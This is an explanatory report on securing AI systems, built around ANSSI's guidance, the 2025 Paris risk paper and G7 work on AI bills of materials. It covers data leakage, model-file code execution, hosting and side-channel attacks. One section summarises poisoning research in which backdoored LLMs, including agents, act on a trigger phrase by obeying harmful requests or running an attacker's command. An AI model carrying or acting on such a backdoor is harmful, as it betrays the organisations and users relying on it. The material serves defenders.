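The French edition is firmer on some of these points. It says that organisations must adjust the level of autonomy, whereas the English edition lists this advice among good practices. It also places the risk analysis before any deployment.

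### The questions and the checklist

An appendix turns the guidelines into 13 questions and more than 40 actions. Five of the questions concern suppliers: what the system depends on, whether vendors meet security standards, how reputable and financially sound they are, whether a cloud service is necessary, and whether the organisation could get its data back. On the last point, the agencies want both a contract clause and a check that the transfer is feasible. Transferring many years of records could take longer than the contract's notice period.

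Three questions are about the system's purpose, the law and personal data. Two are about access, including whether the organisation applies least privilege (giving each user or component only the access its task requires). The remaining three are whether a malfunction could endanger the organisation, whether its models are valuable enough to keep confidential, and whether each phase has a security baseline.

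The actions come in eight groups:

| Group | Examples of actions |
|---|---|
| General | Limit the automation of critical actions on other systems; assess the effect of a failure on the whole organisation |
| Infrastructure and architecture | Define the AI system's part in decisions; control access to critical components |
| Deployment plan | Make sure that growth does not weaken security; build in privacy from the start |
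| Resources | Use secure file formats for models; verify model files before loading them |
| Learning process | Restrict the data the system can access; protect and clean the training data |
| Application | Require multi-factor authentication for administrators; filter out malicious instructions |
| Organisational strategy | Document design choices; plan how to work without the AI system |
| Preventive measures | Train staff; audit the system regularly |

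Many of these items would appear in a checklist for any business software. Those on model files, training data and malicious instructions are more specific to AI. The agencies do not say which actions are for the developer and which are for the customer. For example, the list includes advice on cleaning training data, which a company that buys a finished chatbot has never seen. The company can still use the list to question its supplier.

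### Five requests to policy-makers

The agencies ask governments to support research on attacks against AI, privacy-preserving computing methods and new offensive uses of AI. They also ask for support for the capacity to evaluate and certify the security of AI models, applications, data and infrastructure against shared standards. A buyer could then rely on an independent assessment instead of the supplier's claims.

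The agencies also ask for clear guidance on secure deployment and hosting that draws on existing regulations and shares lessons from experience. They call for dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and AI safety institutes, the public bodies that evaluate advanced models, to share information on threats and define who is responsible for what. Finally, they ask for international discussions to continue after the summit.

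### Limits, and the case for a short text

The agencies do not rank the paper's scenarios or actions, so an organisation that can afford only a few measures cannot tell from the paper which to choose. They also give no incident counts, attack success rates or costs. For example, they state that users tend to underestimate the risks, but cite no survey or other figure to support this.

ANSSI roughly ranked the threats in its press release five days later. It called conventional cyberattacks the most credible threat to AI systems and considered AI-specific attacks less credible in the near future. By that ranking, compromised hosting and stolen accounts would be more credible threats than poisoning. The ranking would have been useful in the paper itself. However, it dates from February 2025, and ANSSI published no data with it.

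The paper also leaves out attacks carried out with AI, apart from a paragraph in the introduction, because the agencies consider the subject well covered by academic papers and other frameworks. This is a reasonable way to keep the text short, but attacks using AI are hard to separate from attacks on AI systems in a risk analysis. The agencies write that AI lowers the expertise needed for an attack and increases its scale. If so, it also makes a break-in at an AI system's host more likely, and a team that ignores this will score the likelihood too low.

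There is still a good case for a paper of this kind. Nineteen agencies, two of them intelligence services, would probably have struggled to agree on one ranking, because their countries face different attackers. They could agree that AI systems need ordinary security first, that connections create attack paths and that autonomy should depend on risk. A security manager can show a 13-page paper carrying the agencies' names to a board that would not read a technical manual. For technical detail, the appendix refers readers to longer works, including the 2024 guide and a NIST taxonomy of attacks.

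ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025) describes a crisis exercise based on the paper, held on 11 February 2025 with about 200 professionals of 20 nationalities. ANSSI organised it because it thought AI and cybersecurity experts cooperated too little. Guided by 11 questions, the participants worked through two compromises of an AI supply chain. Some of the recommendations from the exercise are more concrete than the paper's. They include penetration tests on models, a limited release for security testing before wider deployment, and public alerts that data scientists can understand. ANSSI published the exercise materials in English so that other organisations could repeat the exercise.

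### What came of the call for dialogue

ANSSI took over the presidency of the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group on 1 January 2026, according to ANSSI's *The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group*, and hosted its plenary meeting in Paris on 27 May. The group brings together the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, including the United States and Japan, which had not signed the Paris paper.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) set four priorities in its declaration: the move to quantum-resistant encryption, the risks of advanced AI, the security of telecommunications, and the security of small and medium-sized enterprises. On AI, the agencies covered risks both "from and to" the technology, including its offensive use, which the Paris paper had left out. They expect attackers to automate more of their work. To counter this, the agencies propose basic security, modernisation and faster patching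 of the most critical vulnerabilities. They also name model poisoning, supply chain compromise and data theft as threats to AI systems.

The declaration welcomed one finished document on AI, a list of minimum elements for an AI software bill of materials, which Germany and Italy had negotiated. The list makes the Paris paper's advice on mapping supply chains somewhat more concrete.

Certification has moved more slowly. Participants in the 2025 exercise again asked for it and pointed to the standards that Article 40 of the EU AI Act calls for. A year later, the G7 agencies wrote that international standards "could help" countries secure models and suggested looking at those that exist or are in development, but they did not announce a certification scheme. The group's next publication, in September 2026, was a call to action on quantum-safe encryption signed by all seven national agencies,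 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *G7 Urges Fast-Track on Quantum-Safe Cybersecurity Rules* (2026).

The evidence of cooperation with AI safety institutes is mixed. ActuIA reports that ANSSI took part in creating INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation and security. According to the G7 Research Group, leaders at the June 2026 G7 summit in Evian encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and "relevant institutions in existing G7 groups". That phrase could include AI safety institutes, but it does not commit anyone to working with them.

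France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, then went further and proposed a high-level G7 group to test advanced models and share information on risks and incidents. The United States did not support the plan and wanted to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US did not support France’s initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), which relays a report by Politico Europe. A White House official called the proposal vague and worried about bureaucracy. After a ministers' meeting on 20 October, France could publish only a summary in its own name as G7 president, which included the group as an option to consider. France planned to resume the talks in December.

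On 9 November, governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, backed a separate French appeal for independent evaluations and better incident reporting. Britain offered the expertise of its AI Security Institute, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or penalties. The United States takes over the presidency of the G7 cybersecurity group in 2027, so it will have a large say in whether the group's work on AI continues.

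## Protecting training data, model files and components from suppliers

Most of ANSSI's advice on data in the 2024 guide is based on the premise that a model is as sensitive as the data used to train it, including any data developers later use to retrain it. A company that trains a model on confidential contracts therefore has to protect the model as carefully as the contracts.

### How training data leaks from a model

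An LLM learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text. It mostly learns general patterns, but it can also memorise particular passages, especially ones that appear many times. A user who types the beginning of a memorised passage may get the rest of it, which is called regurgitation. Even an answer that only paraphrases the original can reveal details such as the price in a contract.

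Membership inference is an attack that reveals whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker starts with the record, or a good guess at it, and looks for signs that the model was trained on it, such as a higher probability than the model gives to similar texts. This can expose private information even if the attacker already has the record. Leautier (2025), in *Foray into the security toolbox of large language models (1/2)*, mentions a model trained on data from patients with a particular disease. Showing that a person's record was in that data would reveal their diagnosis.

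ANSSI warns that someone who steals a model's parameters may also be able to recover some of the training data. An organisation that publishes its model takes a similar risk.

There may be easier ways to get the data than these attacks. According to CNIL's *Ensuring the security of an AI system's development* (2024), the most likely risks are in other parts of the system, such as backups, interfaces and communications. An intruder who can copy an unencrypted backup of the training data does not need to query the model. Encrypting backups and restricting access to the data are therefore worth doing before buying a specialised defence against membership inference.

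### Access rights and the salary file

In an ordinary file store, each document has a list of people who may open it. These permissions are lost in training, because every text adjusts the same set of parameters and the model uses those parameters for every user. No separate part of the network holds a particular file, so an administrator cannot restrict access to that file's content within the model. ANSSI notes that an organisation can still manage access rights to the documents it keeps for retrieval if the database supports roles and permissions.

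Suppose a company wants its assistant to answer payroll questions, but only the HR department may open the salary file. If a developer fine-tunes the model on the file, an HR officer who asks what an engineer earns may get the right figure. So may one of the engineer's colleagues, because the model uses the same parameters for every user. The company could train the model to refuse, or filter its output, but the colleague can keep rephrasing the question.

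If the company leaves the file in its document store, the system checks who is asking before it searches. It finds the file and adds the relevant line to the query when the HR officer asks, but it skips the file when the colleague asks, so the model does not receive the salary. The company can also correct a salary or withdraw somebody's access without retraining the model.

This works only if the search uses the employee's own access rights. A search tool that opens every file through a single account, like the one in the ministry example, would still show the colleague the salary. The vector database needs the same care because it is built from the original documents. If HR restricts a file but the database keeps the old permissions, people who have lost access to the file can still retrieve its contents through the search.

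Three recommendations follow from this difference between training and retrieval. In R18, ANSSI strongly recommends training a model only on data that its users are allowed to see. When users have different rights, a shared model should be trained only on data that all of them may see. A company could instead train a separate model for each group, but it would have to pay for and maintain all of them.

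Under R8, the organisation decides before the project starts which data to use for training and which to leave for retrieval. It also has to decide when to retrain the model and on what data. This matters because some organisations improve a model with users' queries and its answers. If the HR officer's conversations go into the next round of training, the salaries move from a store with access rights into a model without them. The company may then be in breach of R18 a few months after launch, even if it complied at first.

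In R7, ANSSI recommends an inventory of the data in each phase: training data, test data, documents for retrieval, users' queries and the system's answers. An organisation with its own confidential model can also include the parameters. ANSSI says the inventory is difficult because data sets for LLMs are very large, change with retraining and often mix public, private and partners' data. A team that merges its data before making the inventory may no longer be able to tell which records came from a partner under a confidentiality agreement.

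When a project needs sensitive data for training, the team can remove identifying details or generate artificial records that resemble the real ones. ANSSI accepts both methods but warns that attackers may identify people by comparing the records with other data sets. For example, a record without a name could still be traced to someone if it lists their age, job and town, and they are the only 58-year-old pilot there.

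Leautier lists other ways to reduce leaks. Developers can remove duplicate passages, which makes memorisation less likely. They can also use differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit what the model can reveal about any one person. Enough noise can make the model anonymous, but it may also make its answers worse. According to Leautier, most of the available measures offer no formal guarantee.

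### Hashes, signatures and retraining

An attacker may want to change the training data instead of reading it. In R19, ANSSI recommends protecting the integrity of this data throughout training, for example by checking a hash or a signature. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character produces a different hash. The team computes the hash when it approves a data set and again before each training run. If the two hashes differ, the data has changed.

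An intruder who can change both the data and the recorded hash can defeat this check. To make that harder, the person who approves the data can sign it digitally with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. The intruder would then need the private key too, so the team should keep it outside the training environment.

R20 extends the checks to the finished model's files and everything else the system needs to work, including scripts and programs. Without these checks, an attacker could replace the model on the production server without touching the training data.

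A matching hash proves only that a file has not changed since somebody computed the hash. If the data was already poisoned by then, every later check will still succeed. CNIL therefore also recommends keeping a history of changes to each data set and recording which version the developers used to train each model. If a team discovers a malicious record, it can then find the models trained on it and return to an earlier version of the data.

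In R21, ANSSI strongly advises against retraining a model directly in production. It also advises avoiding, where possible, continuous online learning, in which a model learns from users' input as it arrives. Online learning lets anyone who can query the model add to its training data. It also makes the file checks in R20 much less useful, because the model's parameters keep changing for legitimate reasons.

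The alternative is to collect new data, select and test it, and retrain the model in its own environment before redeploying it. ANSSI says an organisation can do this on a fixed schedule (monthly, for example), when performance falls below a threshold, when the data goes out of date, or on demand. The model is not updated between rounds of training, but retrieval can supply the latest documents for many business uses.

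### Model files that run code

Developers save a model's parameters in files, and loading some types of file can also run code. One such type is pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can call functions, so an attacker can add a call that runs a command on the computer. The command runs as soon as somebody loads the file, with the same permissions as the program that loaded it. A data scientist who only wants to try out a downloaded model could therefore give an attacker access to the company's training data.

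Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing models, introduced the safetensors format in 2022 to prevent this. A safetensors file contains a header that describes the blocks of numbers in the file, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading program reads them into memory and has no instructions to execute. In R6, ANSSI recommends formats such as safetensors and says organisations should forbid unsafe ones such as pickle.

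Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (2026), a paper on a scanner for pickle files, surveyed 10,023 recently created, popular repositories on Hugging Face and found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%). Hugging Face's own scanner had results for 8,859 of the files and labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". These labels don't prove that a file is malicious or harmless, but a company has to investigate further or refuse the files labelled "caution", which were a third of those with results.

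There is also direct evidence of attacks. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* (2026) cites an earlier scan that found 91 malicious models and nine malicious data set scripts. It also cites work by the security company JFrog on code that evades scanners, for example by waiting before it runs, so the number of known malicious models is a minimum.

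Safetensors has spread slowly, even though it is free and safer. In the same study, only 6.6% of models used it. This figure and the 9.3% for pickle come from different samples, so they are not directly comparable. *PickleBall* (2025) found that monthly downloads of pickle models were still increasing among repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Developers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the old pickle file beside it for compatibility. A company that wants to follow R6 should therefore configure its software to refuse pickle files, since choosing a repository that offers safetensors is not enough.

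R6 leaves two other ways for a supplier's model to cause harm. A repository may contain Python scripts that run when the software loads the model, whatever the format of the parameter file. A file in a safe format can also contain the parameters of a poisoned model, because the format protects the computer that loads the model but does not make the model's answers trustworthy.

### Libraries, data sources and development practice

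In R3, ANSSI recommends mapping all the libraries and external modules in a project and assessing how far the organisation can trust each one. The map should include packages that developers installed on the advice of an AI coding assistant, because the assistant may have invented the package name. ANSSI provides no scoring system for trust, but a team could reasonably look at who maintains a library, how quickly they fix vulnerabilities and how many other packages it depends on.

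R4 applies the same approach to outside data, including training sets from the internet, documents for retrieval and the test sets that developers use to measure a model's performance. Test sets are easy to forget because the model doesn't learn from them, but a faulty model may pass if an attacker removes the difficult cases. For assessing a data set, ANSSI refers to CNIL's criteria and to *Datasheets for Datasets*, a proposal for documenting a data set's origin and purpose.

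R5 is to apply DevSecOps, the practice of making security part of software development and operation from the beginning. ANSSI gives these examples:

- Give users of the automated build and deployment tools only the access they need.
- Manage passwords, keys and other secrets safely in every phase.
- Test the source code automatically, both by examining the text and by running the program.
- Protect the code with access rights, multi-factor authentication and signatures.
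- Use secure programming languages, including for fine-tuning scripts.

None of this is specific to AI, but AI projects have reasons to take it seriously. For example, a fine-tuning script can read the training data and write the model file, even if it looks like a researcher's temporary tool. An attacker who changes the script can do both without breaking into the production system.

### The G7 list of components

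In R3 and R4, ANSSI recommends that an organisation make a map but does not specify what it should contain. The G7 cybersecurity agencies filled much of this gap in May 2026, when they published a list of minimum elements for an AI software bill of materials (SBOM). An SBOM lists the components in a piece of software. BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (June 2025) had set out the idea of a version for AI, and experts from the G7 agencies worked out the details between August 2025 and February 2026.

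The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) sorts 50 elements into seven clusters. The last column of the table below gives examples of what an organisation would still have to find out.

| Cluster | Examples of what the supplier lists | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Author, date and signature of the list; the tool that produced it | Whether the author had complete information |
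| System | Components, producer, data flows, use of customers' data | Whether the customer has added other connections |
| Models | Producer, version, hash, training methods, earlier models it builds on | Whether the model has a hidden trigger |
| Data sets | Origin, collection method, hash, sensitivity, licence | Whether any records are malicious |
| Infrastructure | Supporting software; a link to a hardware list | Whether the operator configured it safely |
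| Security | Protective measures, certifications, known vulnerabilities | Whether the measures stop a new attack |
| Performance | Security benchmarks, uptime, response time | How the system behaves outside the tests |

These elements add to the usual ones for software. ANSSI and BSI were among the signatories of a separate general list, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published on 29 July 2026.

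The list is most useful after somebody has discovered a problem. If researchers find malicious records in a public data set, a company with complete lists can search them for every model trained on that data set. Without the lists, the company would have to write to each supplier and wait for a reply. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) describes faster responses to vulnerabilities and breaches as a benefit of such lists.

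But the elements are voluntary, and a supplier can leave out the ones it considers secret. Someone other than the model's producer may also write the list. If that person has no access to the model file, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group wants the entry for the file's hash to read "unknown", and the customer then cannot check whether the supplier has replaced the model. Even an accurate entry can be of little help, since "web crawling" may correctly describe the origin of billions of pages without identifying who wrote them.

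The agencies write that an SBOM does not provide enough security by itself, and that organisations need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. They considered including an element describing the system's autonomy, which would help a customer estimate how much damage a compromised system could do. They left it out, noting that jurisdictions may deal with autonomy in other ways, including through safety requirements. A customer would therefore have to ask the supplier about autonomy separately.

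### How much effort poisoning takes

The Paris risk paper of February 2025 states that poisoning takes considerable effort. Eight months later, researchers from the AI developer Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published the largest experiment on the subject up to then. In earlier studies, researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more data.

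To test this, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for efficient training. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data and ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

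The researchers tried to create a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appears. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the phrase, then random tokens. They measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the phrase.

With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, and the largest model trained on 260 billion, so the poisoned share was

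*420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%*

For the smallest model, the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the data, a share more than 20 times as large. The number of documents therefore mattered much more than their share. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger phrase. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

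One person could write 250 documents, so this part of the attack takes little effort. But the backdoor in the main experiment only made models produce gibberish, a simple behaviour that does limited damage. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters. The researchers did not test whether the backdoors from pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

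The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Anthropic argues in its own account of the study that this was always the main difficulty. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer, so learning that 250 documents are enough doesn't help them much.

Two studies from 2026 tested whether backdoors survive later training and reached different results. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* describes an experiment on fine-tuning data with 4,500 examples of a model refusing harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of them, or 90 examples, made the model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then deactivated the backdoor.

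Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the pretraining data of agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived three later stages of clean training, including preference training, and made the agent run a command the attacker had chosen. With 0.1% of the data poisoned and a trigger that looks like ordinary text, the attack succeeded on 13% of test prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% for one with 1.7 billion and 93% for one with 4 billion. The researchers counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked, so the rate for a single attempt is lower.

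The difference may come from what the clean training taught. Preference training on safe answers corrects a model that obeys harmful requests, but it may have little effect on which command an agent runs. The two teams also poisoned different stages, which could explain the difference too, and their results do not firmly establish either explanation.

| | Souly and colleagues | *Sequential Data Poisoning* | Hu and colleagues |
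|---|---|---|---|
| **Stage poisoned** | Pretraining (main experiment) | Fine-tuning | Pretraining |
| **Amount of poison** | 250 documents | 90 examples | About 500,000 documents for the main result |
| **Behaviour after the trigger** | Gibberish | Obeys harmful requests | Runs the attacker's command |
| **After clean later training** | Not tested on these models | Backdoor deactivated | Backdoor survived |

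Poisoning half a million documents would take considerable effort. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500, with a different trigger that the attacker has to place in the agent's input. The agent then ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% when the same trigger was used with half a million documents. An attacker who can reach thousands of users might accept the lower rate, though it comes from a single model. The team expects larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but it didn't test any above 4 billion parameters.

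The Paris paper's claim is therefore still plausible for an outsider who wants to plant a harmful behaviour in a large commercial model through the public web, but it is too reassuring for a company that fine-tunes a model on its own data. A contractor who prepares that data already has access and might need only about a hundred examples. The company may also skip preference training, leaving no later stage to remove the backdoor. For such a company, knowing who added each record is at least as important as checking a downloaded data set. The experiments all used language models, so they don't test the Paris paper's example of a poisoned camera system.

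Ordinary quality tests are unlikely to reveal poisoning. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models did as well as clean ones on capability tests and almost never produced the malicious command without the trigger. Filters on the training data would have to catch nearly every poisoned document, some of which read like normal technical writing. Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to control what the agent does by running it in an isolated environment with few permissions, checking each command before it runs, and asking a person to confirm the risky ones.

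## Where the system runs and who can reach its data

In R11 of the 2024 guide, ANSSI recommends that hosting security match the project's needs in all three phases. It is strictest about training, where an intruder can poison the model as well as steal data.

R11 covers data in storage, in transit and during processing, which is when data is hardest to protect from a host. An organisation can encrypt its disks and network connections, but an ordinary server has to decrypt a document, such as a contract, before a model can process it. Somebody with full control of the server can usually copy the text from memory at that point, so choosing a host largely means choosing whom to trust with the unencrypted data.

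### From the organisation's own servers to a public chatbot

ANSSI does not present hosting as a scale, but its recommendations fit one:

| Where the system runs | Who could reach the unencrypted data | What the 2024 guide asks |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own servers | Its administrators | Separate environments, an isolated zone and secure administration (R10, R12, R28) |
| A public cloud with ANSSI's SecNumCloud qualification | Also the host's staff, under audited rules | The same, plus this type of cloud if the data is sensitive, the system is critical or the users are not trusted (R14) |
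| Another public cloud | Also the host's staff, and perhaps foreign authorities | The same, and only if none of the conditions in R14 applies |
| A public AI service, such as ChatGPT | Also the company that runs the service, which may train its models on the data | No sensitive data (R34) |

In *Risques associés à l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle dans le monde professionnel* (2025), France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, advises companies to prefer AI that runs on their own systems (the first row), because all the data then stays there. This option is not always the safest, since a small firm with one part-time administrator may take weeks to install a security update that a large host installs in a day.

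When an organisation opens a system to the internet, for remote staff or for the public, ANSSI asks for a secure gateway (R13). Users connect to a reverse proxy, a server that passes their requests on, so they never connect to the AI system directly. One firewall filters traffic on the internet side, and another filters it before it reaches the AI system. ANSSI advises against running the firewalls, the proxy and the log server on the same hypervisor, since an attacker who took it over could disable them all. It also tells organisations not to use their internal staff directory for logins, because a flaw in the chatbot's login page could then expose passwords that also work on the mail server.

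R33 adds further measures for services open to the public, because anyone can attack them and a foolish answer can damage the organisation's reputation. ANSSI wants the organisation to:

- train the model only on public data
- make users log in
- analyse all queries, and check answers before sending them
- keep each user's history confidential
- protect the service against floods of traffic and secure its web pages.

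The login requirement will be hard for some public bodies to accept. A town with a chatbot about bin collection would have to ask residents to create accounts, and would then hold personal data it did not need before, but it could block a user who sends thousands of queries. ANSSI makes no exception for harmless services, so the town would have to decide whether this protection justifies requiring accounts and holding the data.

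### Separating the three phases

In R12, ANSSI recommends separate environments for training, deployment and production, and lists four ways to separate them. Suppose an insurer is training a model on claims files and an attacker breaks into its test server. If each environment has its own network, the attacker cannot connect directly from that server to the training data. If each has its own physical servers or hypervisors, an attacker who escapes from a virtual machine does not reach a machine that also runs production. With separate disks, the test server cannot access the claims files, and with separate accounts, a password found on it does not work elsewhere.

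Under R28, the insurer separates the AI system from its other applications. The chatbot takes text from many people and may be easier to compromise than the payroll system. If the two share a network zone, an attacker who controls the chatbot's server can look for weaknesses in payroll.

| Barrier | Attack it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks (R12) | An intruder on the test server connects to the training data | Traffic over connections that the firewall allows |
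| Separate servers or hypervisors (R12) | Malicious code escapes from a test machine into a production machine | An attack on production itself |
| Separate storage (R12) | A test account reads the training files | Training files that a developer copied into the test environment |
| Separate accounts and secrets (R12) | A stolen test password opens production | A stolen production password |
| The AI system's own zone (R28) | An intruder on the chatbot's server scans other business applications | Misuse of a plugin that has permission to reach them |
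| Dedicated administration workstations (R10, R22) | A malicious email on an administrator's everyday laptop captures a privileged password | A dishonest administrator |

Duplicating environments is expensive, especially when each needs graphics processors. ANSSI accepts logical separation of networks, in which the environments share cables and switches but configuration keeps their traffic apart. It also accepts logical separation as a minimum for storage. A company that buys a finished model and never retrains it can do without a training environment.

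### Administrators and the deployment chain

The finished model has to move from training to production, which leaves a gap in the separation between them. Most teams automate this move with a deployment chain, a set of tools that tests and installs new versions. An attacker who controls the chain can use its permissions to install a poisoned model without breaking through a firewall. In R22, ANSSI therefore recommends running deployments from a separate administration network, using secured workstations that administrators reserve for this work.

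R10 covers privileged access more generally. It requires approval for retraining, changes to data sets, and operations such as changing the host or connecting a new application. Administrators get only the rights they need. ANSSI also recommends temporary login tokens. An attacker who copies a token that expires after an hour can use it for at most an hour, whereas a copied password may work for months.

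ANSSI wants the same level of security in development as in production. Developers often install tools freely and share test accounts. But an AI team's development environment may hold the real training data and the only copy of the model, so an attacker may find more of value there than on the production server.

### Why graphics processors need separation

LLMs usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. While a GPU works, its memory can hold the model's parameters and the text of users' conversations. In R16, ANSSI recommends reserving physical GPUs for the AI system instead of sharing them with other business applications. Several models may share a GPU if they have the same sensitivity and the same security requirements.

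Virtual machines complicate this, because a hypervisor can run several of them on one computer and give one of them control of a GPU. A GPU can read and write the computer's main memory without the main processor handling each transfer. Malicious code in that virtual machine could therefore try to use the GPU to read another virtual machine's memory.

An input–output memory management unit (IOMMU) is hardware that stops a GPU assigned to one virtual machine from accessing memory outside that machine. It sits between the GPU and main memory, checks each request against a table that the hypervisor controls, and allows the request only if the address belongs to that virtual machine.

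ANSSI prefers a hypervisor dedicated to the AI system and accepts hardware filtering, such as an IOMMU, as the minimum. It describes the filter as restricting virtual machines' access to the memory on the GPU card, which is slightly misleading because an IOMMU mainly protects the computer's main memory from the card. It doesn't erase what one customer leaves in the GPU's memory before the next customer uses it. An organisation that rents GPUs by the hour should ask the host how it clears them. A dedicated card mostly avoids the problem.

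### What encrypted traffic gives away

A side channel is information that a system gives off as it works, such as the time it takes or the energy it uses. In R17, ANSSI recommends ensuring that an attacker cannot use side channels to reconstruct a model's answers. It cites a 2024 study by Weiss and colleagues, which showed that encryption alone does not hide a chatbot's replies. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) explains how the attack works.

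Many chatbots send a reply while the model is still generating it, one token at a time, so that the user doesn't have to wait. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the words but not their length:

*size of the encrypted text = size of the original text + a constant*

If the reply "Your contract ends in May" is sent with each word in its own packet and the constant is 30 bytes, an observer on the network sees packets of 34, 39, 35, 33 and 34 bytes. Subtracting 30 from each gives word lengths of 4, 9, 5, 3 and 4, counting the space before each word after the first. This pattern rules out most sentences, but many still fit. Weiss and colleagues used a language model to produce plausible sentences with the right sequence of lengths. The attacker doesn't break the encryption and only has to see the traffic, as an internet provider or the operator of a café's Wi-Fi can.

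A service can make this harder by sending several tokens in each packet. McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether an observer could still identify a question's topic. They had an LLM write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each one to the model under test 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions, recorded the size and timing of the encrypted packets, and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering questions. They kept 20 of the versions for the final test, so a classifier could not succeed by recognising wording it had already seen.

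They repeated this for 28 models from major providers. The attack scored above 98% for 17 of them on a measure that combines missed targets and false alarms, where 100% is perfect. It scored 82% to 84% against Google's Gemini models and 71% to 78% against Amazon's Nova models, possibly because these companies group more tokens together.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected that, for 17 models, an observer could find 5% to 20% of conversations about money laundering with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 were on that topic. This projection is uncertain because a classifier that raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 1 in 3,900 (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). At that rate, the observer would get two or three false alarms for every money-laundering conversation that took place, and would miss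 most of those conversations. A prosecutor might find that too unreliable, but a government looking for people to watch more closely might accept it.

The researchers tested adding random bytes to packets, grouping tokens, and inserting fake packets. Each fix made the attack less effective, but none stopped it. McDonald and Bar Or also worked with providers on initial countermeasures. *NetEcho* (2025) helps explain why grouping is not enough. Models tend to generate tokens at regular intervals, so the wait before a packet helps an observer estimate how many tokens it contains. The study lists six kinds of leak across seven combinations of deployment and defence.

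Sending the whole reply at once would hide the individual tokens, but the user would have to wait, and an attacker could still learn something from the total time. McDonald and Bar Or cite Zhang and colleagues, who showed that response time indicates how many tokens a model produced, which sometimes lets an attacker infer the language of a translation. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks in LLMs, also describes attacks on methods that speed up generation when text is easy to predict. With those methods, the speed of a reply can reveal something about the conversation.

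Another attack uses the cache, where a service stores earlier work so it can answer similar queries faster. An attacker who shares the same server sends guesses at other users' queries and times the replies. An unusually fast reply suggests someone else recently asked the same thing. Giving the AI system its own servers keeps out strangers, but an employee could still try this on colleagues unless the system keeps a separate cache for each user.

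Current fixes therefore can't fully meet R17, at least for a chatbot that streams its replies over the internet, and ANSSI gives no method for doing so. A company can reduce the risk by combining the fixes and keeping the traffic on its own network, where fewer outsiders can watch it. For most companies, a stolen password or a badly configured database is probably a more urgent problem.

### What SecNumCloud requires

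SecNumCloud is ANSSI's security qualification for cloud services. Version 3.2 of its rules, *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), sets technical requirements and limits where a provider can operate and who can own it.

The provider must separate the network traffic of different customers, or groups of customers, and use encryption or physical separation to isolate its internal traffic from any other system. An independent, ANSSI-qualified auditor checks the service every year. When a contract ends, the provider must give 21 days' notice and then securely erase the customer's data. It must also let customers retrieve their data in a documented format. Two contract rules are especially useful for AI. The provider may not use data that customers send or generate, which should rule out training a model on their queries, and customers can leave without a penalty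 if the service loses its qualification.

Other requirements deal with foreign law. American law, for example, can oblige an American company to hand over data that it stores in Europe. ANSSI's rules address this in several ways:

- The provider stores and processes customers' data in the EU, and administers the service from there. Support staff may work elsewhere if the provider controls and supervises their access from the EU.
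- The provider has its head office in an EU country. No single shareholder from outside the EU may hold more than 24% of the capital or votes, and all such shareholders together may not hold more than 39%. They may not have a veto or appoint most of the board.
- If the provider relies on a foreign company, for example for software, that company must have no technical means of obtaining the data.
- The provider must also be able to keep the service running without that company, using its own skills or services available from at least two others. This does not apply if the supplier has a SecNumCloud qualification itself.

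A foreign court can order a company to hand over data, but the order has little effect if the company cannot access the data. This protection may still be incomplete, since the section on foreign law does not forbid a provider from having subsidiaries outside the EU, and the rules elsewhere require it to give customers, on request, information for assessing the risk that foreign law applies to their data. A ministry with very sensitive files should ask for this information before signing a contract.

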